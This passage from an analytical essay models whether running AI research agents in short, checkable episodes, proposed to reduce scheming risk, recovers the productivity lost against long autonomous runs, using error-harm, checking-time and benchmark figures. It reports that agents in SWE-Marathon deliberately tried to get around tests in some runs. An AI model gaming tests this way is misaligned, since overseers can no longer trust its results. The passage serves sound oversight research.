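| An undetected error does no harm beyond the lost result (D = 0) | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 12.5% |
| An undetected error does twice as much harm (D = 4) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| The long run has checkpoints (h = 1.1, u = 0.07) | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 29% |

Errors in joining the outputs could erase the gain. The assumed 4% undetected-error rate for short episodes has to include them, because people rely on the finished result, not the separate parts. If these errors pushed the rate above about 11.6%, the recovered share would be negative, even though each part was quicker to check.

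The calculation may also overstate the value of long runs, since it assumes that they can do all the wanted work. If they could do only 63% of it, their net value would fall to 0.44, the same as for short episodes. The SWE-Marathon results make this a realistic concern for the longest tasks, although the success rate on deliberately difficult tasks does not measure what share of ordinary research agents can do.

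### When errors are costly enough to favour short episodes

The more harm an undetected error does (D), the better short episodes compare with the long run, because they are assumed to let fewer errors through. With the starting numbers, short episodes outperform the long run when D is above 5.25, or above 3 if other equally valuable short tasks can fill the freed time. Above these thresholds, they recover more than 100% of the lost productivity.

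A mislabelled graph may do less harm than one sound result does good, which would put D below 1. A false finding that leads a company to release a dangerous model could do thousands of times as much harm. At that level, both methods do more harm than good, and the team shouldn't rely on either without much stronger checks. With the starting numbers, the long run becomes worse than doing nothing when D passes 9, and short episodes do when D passes 24.

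A team doing high-stakes work could also check its long runs more thoroughly. Suppose a second person reads each long report, which takes another 0.6 hours and halves the undetected-error rate to 5%. Short episodes then do better than the long run only when D is above about 10. The checkpoints in the last row of the table would also raise the break-even value of D, from 5.25 to about 8.4.

A company that doesn't pay for the harm its errors do to others will use a lower D, so short episodes could be worthwhile for society even if they look like a loss to the company.

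### When the missing work is essential

In the starting calculation, the people who would have supervised the missing 30% of the work have nothing else useful to do. That is pessimistic if a laboratory has many possible projects. If those people can move to other short tasks of equal value, s rises to 1 and the recovered share rises to about 69%.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that some resources can easily be moved to other work. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened its security rules for work with its model Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. If people's time moved as easily and the new work were equally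 valuable, 85% of the missing 30% would be replaced, so s would be about 0.96 and the recovered share about 61%.

That reading is generous, because OpenAI measured where computers were used, not the value of the results. The restriction also applied to a particular model, not to the length of tasks. Researchers can run an experiment on a different model, but it may not answer their question about Astra.

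If the missing part is essential to a project, replacing it with something else doesn't help. Suppose the interpretability team wants to remove a model's tendency to agree with false statements but can't find the components that take over when the team switches off the first ten. The list of statements and the ranking may be useful elsewhere, but the team still has no method that works. If they have no other use, the project is worth nothing, however carefully people checked them.

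Benchmarks differ similarly in how they treat unfinished work. SWE-Marathon gives a run no credit unless the agent passes the full set of requirements. According to Epoch AI's summary page, *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September 2026 version of FrontierSWE has 34 very long technical tasks and scores each run from 0 to 100%. Some research is still useful when unfinished, such as a survey that covers only seven of ten faults in language models. A proof with a missing step is more like a SWE-Marathon run that fails one requirement.

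The effect of the missing 30% therefore depends on how it is spread across a laboratory's projects. If it all lies in three studies out of ten, the laboratory can finish the other seven and perhaps replace the three. If it is instead an essential 30% of every study, the laboratory may finish nothing.

OpenAI similarly says that a failure at any stage of its own research can hold up the whole process. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become important bottlenecks. If those tasks also don't fit into short episodes, the missing work will become more valuable as AI speeds up everything else, and treating it as a fixed 30% will understate the loss.

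A laboratory could use long runs only for the parts of a project that can't be split into short episodes. With the starting numbers and D = 2, doing 70% of the work in short episodes and 30% in long runs gives a net value of about 0.65 per human hour, close to the 0.70 from long runs alone. This would let the laboratory complete projects in which an essential part can't be split. But it would need a model capable of long runs. If it had to train one on long tasks, it would lose the reduction in scheming risk that Carlsmith hoped to get from training on short ones.

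### How much evidence there is for each input

The 0.7 share of work that fits into short episodes is a guess. Carlsmith lists kinds of alignment research that he thinks systems with short-term goals could do, and Africa describes categories of work, but neither estimates what share of the total these make up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Companies evidently find many uses for short runs, though they may choose them because longer ones are still unreliable. The survey also covered commercial uses, not only research.

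There is a little more evidence about human hours. The ten-week project shows that even a long run done mostly by an agent needs regular attention, and OpenAI's figure shows that interventions are common in much shorter tasks. Neither separates time spent directing from time spent checking. The assumed fall in checking time from 0.6 to 0.5 hours is modest, and is roughly what k = 1.1 would give after adding some time for reminders. But nobody has measured k for research, and if k is 1, checking time wouldn't fall.

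Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much checking an AI needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One possible reason is that some systems are better at signalling which answers are doubtful.

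The assumed error rates would follow if 20% of all results contained an error before checking, and people caught half of the errors in long reports and 80% of those in short outputs. People caught close to half of the errors in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The 80% is a guess. If people caught only 60% of the errors in short outputs, the recovered share of lost productivity would be 14% instead of 30%.

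There is reason to doubt the higher figure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. Targeted checks like these are easier on a short output, but the supervisor still has to think of them.

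Error rates in long runs also depend on the model. In SWE-Marathon, the agent submitted a deliberate attempt to get around the tests in 10.2% of runs. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and zero for one other model. None of the attempts the researchers identified passed, but a supervisor reading a research report wouldn't have such carefully defended tests to rely on.

AI checkers could lower the error rate of long runs too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a system for healthcare tasks in which agents at several levels review one another's work, like nurses, doctors and specialists. The lower levels caught up to 24% of individual agents' errors. If a similar system cut the long run's undetected errors from 10% to 7.6% without using more human time, the run's net value would rise from 0.70 to 0.77, and short episodes would have to recover more of the lost productivity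 to match it.

The harm an error causes depends on what people do with the result, so no single value is correct for every case. A laboratory could estimate the harm separately for each kind of work, for example by recording how much time it lost to earlier mistakes. Those records would miss rare disasters, which may account for most of the expected harm.

All of these inputs may change quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the recent trend in METR's time horizons and projects that by around December 2026, agents will succeed at half of the benchmark tasks that would take a person a working week. It projects that they will reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks between September 2028 and August 2030. These dates assume that the trend continues, and according to the paper, they don't show when agents could reliably build and maintain complete software products.

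If better AI halved the undetected-error rate for both methods, short episodes would overtake long runs only when D was above 11.5, instead of 5.25. Longer tasks would also become possible, and some wouldn't fit into short episodes, so s would fall. But more capable assistants might also write better handovers and need less direction, which would reduce the extra hours short episodes take.

The formula also leaves out elapsed time. Carlsmith expects the period in which alignment research matters most to be worryingly short. A laboratory in a hurry might accept less value per human hour to get an answer sooner, and would then care more about how long work waits for a person to check it.

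### No direct measurement

No published study seems to have measured how much of the lost productivity is regained. The closest studies compare agents working alone with agents that people can guide. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several in which human guidance during a task led to better performance than full autonomy. In one of these, a simulated user worked with the agent, and communication problems increased the number of steps. These studies support involving people during a run, but the agent kept its context throughout, so they don't show how much is lost by starting afresh or regained because shorter outputs are easier to check. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which intermediate checks saved time, has the same limitation.

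A direct comparison of long runs and short episodes would show the loss that remains after easier checking, but the recovered share also depends on how large the loss would have been without easier checking. To estimate that, researchers would have to record separately the time people spent directing the work, joining its parts and checking it, and plant errors to see how many went unnoticed under each method. They could then calculate how much productivity short episodes would have lost if checking had taken as long, and missed as many errors, as it did in the long runs.

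They would also have to include projects that can't be finished in short episodes. Testing only tasks that both methods could complete would in effect set s to 1. With the starting numbers here, they would then report a recovered share of 69% when the true figure was 30%.
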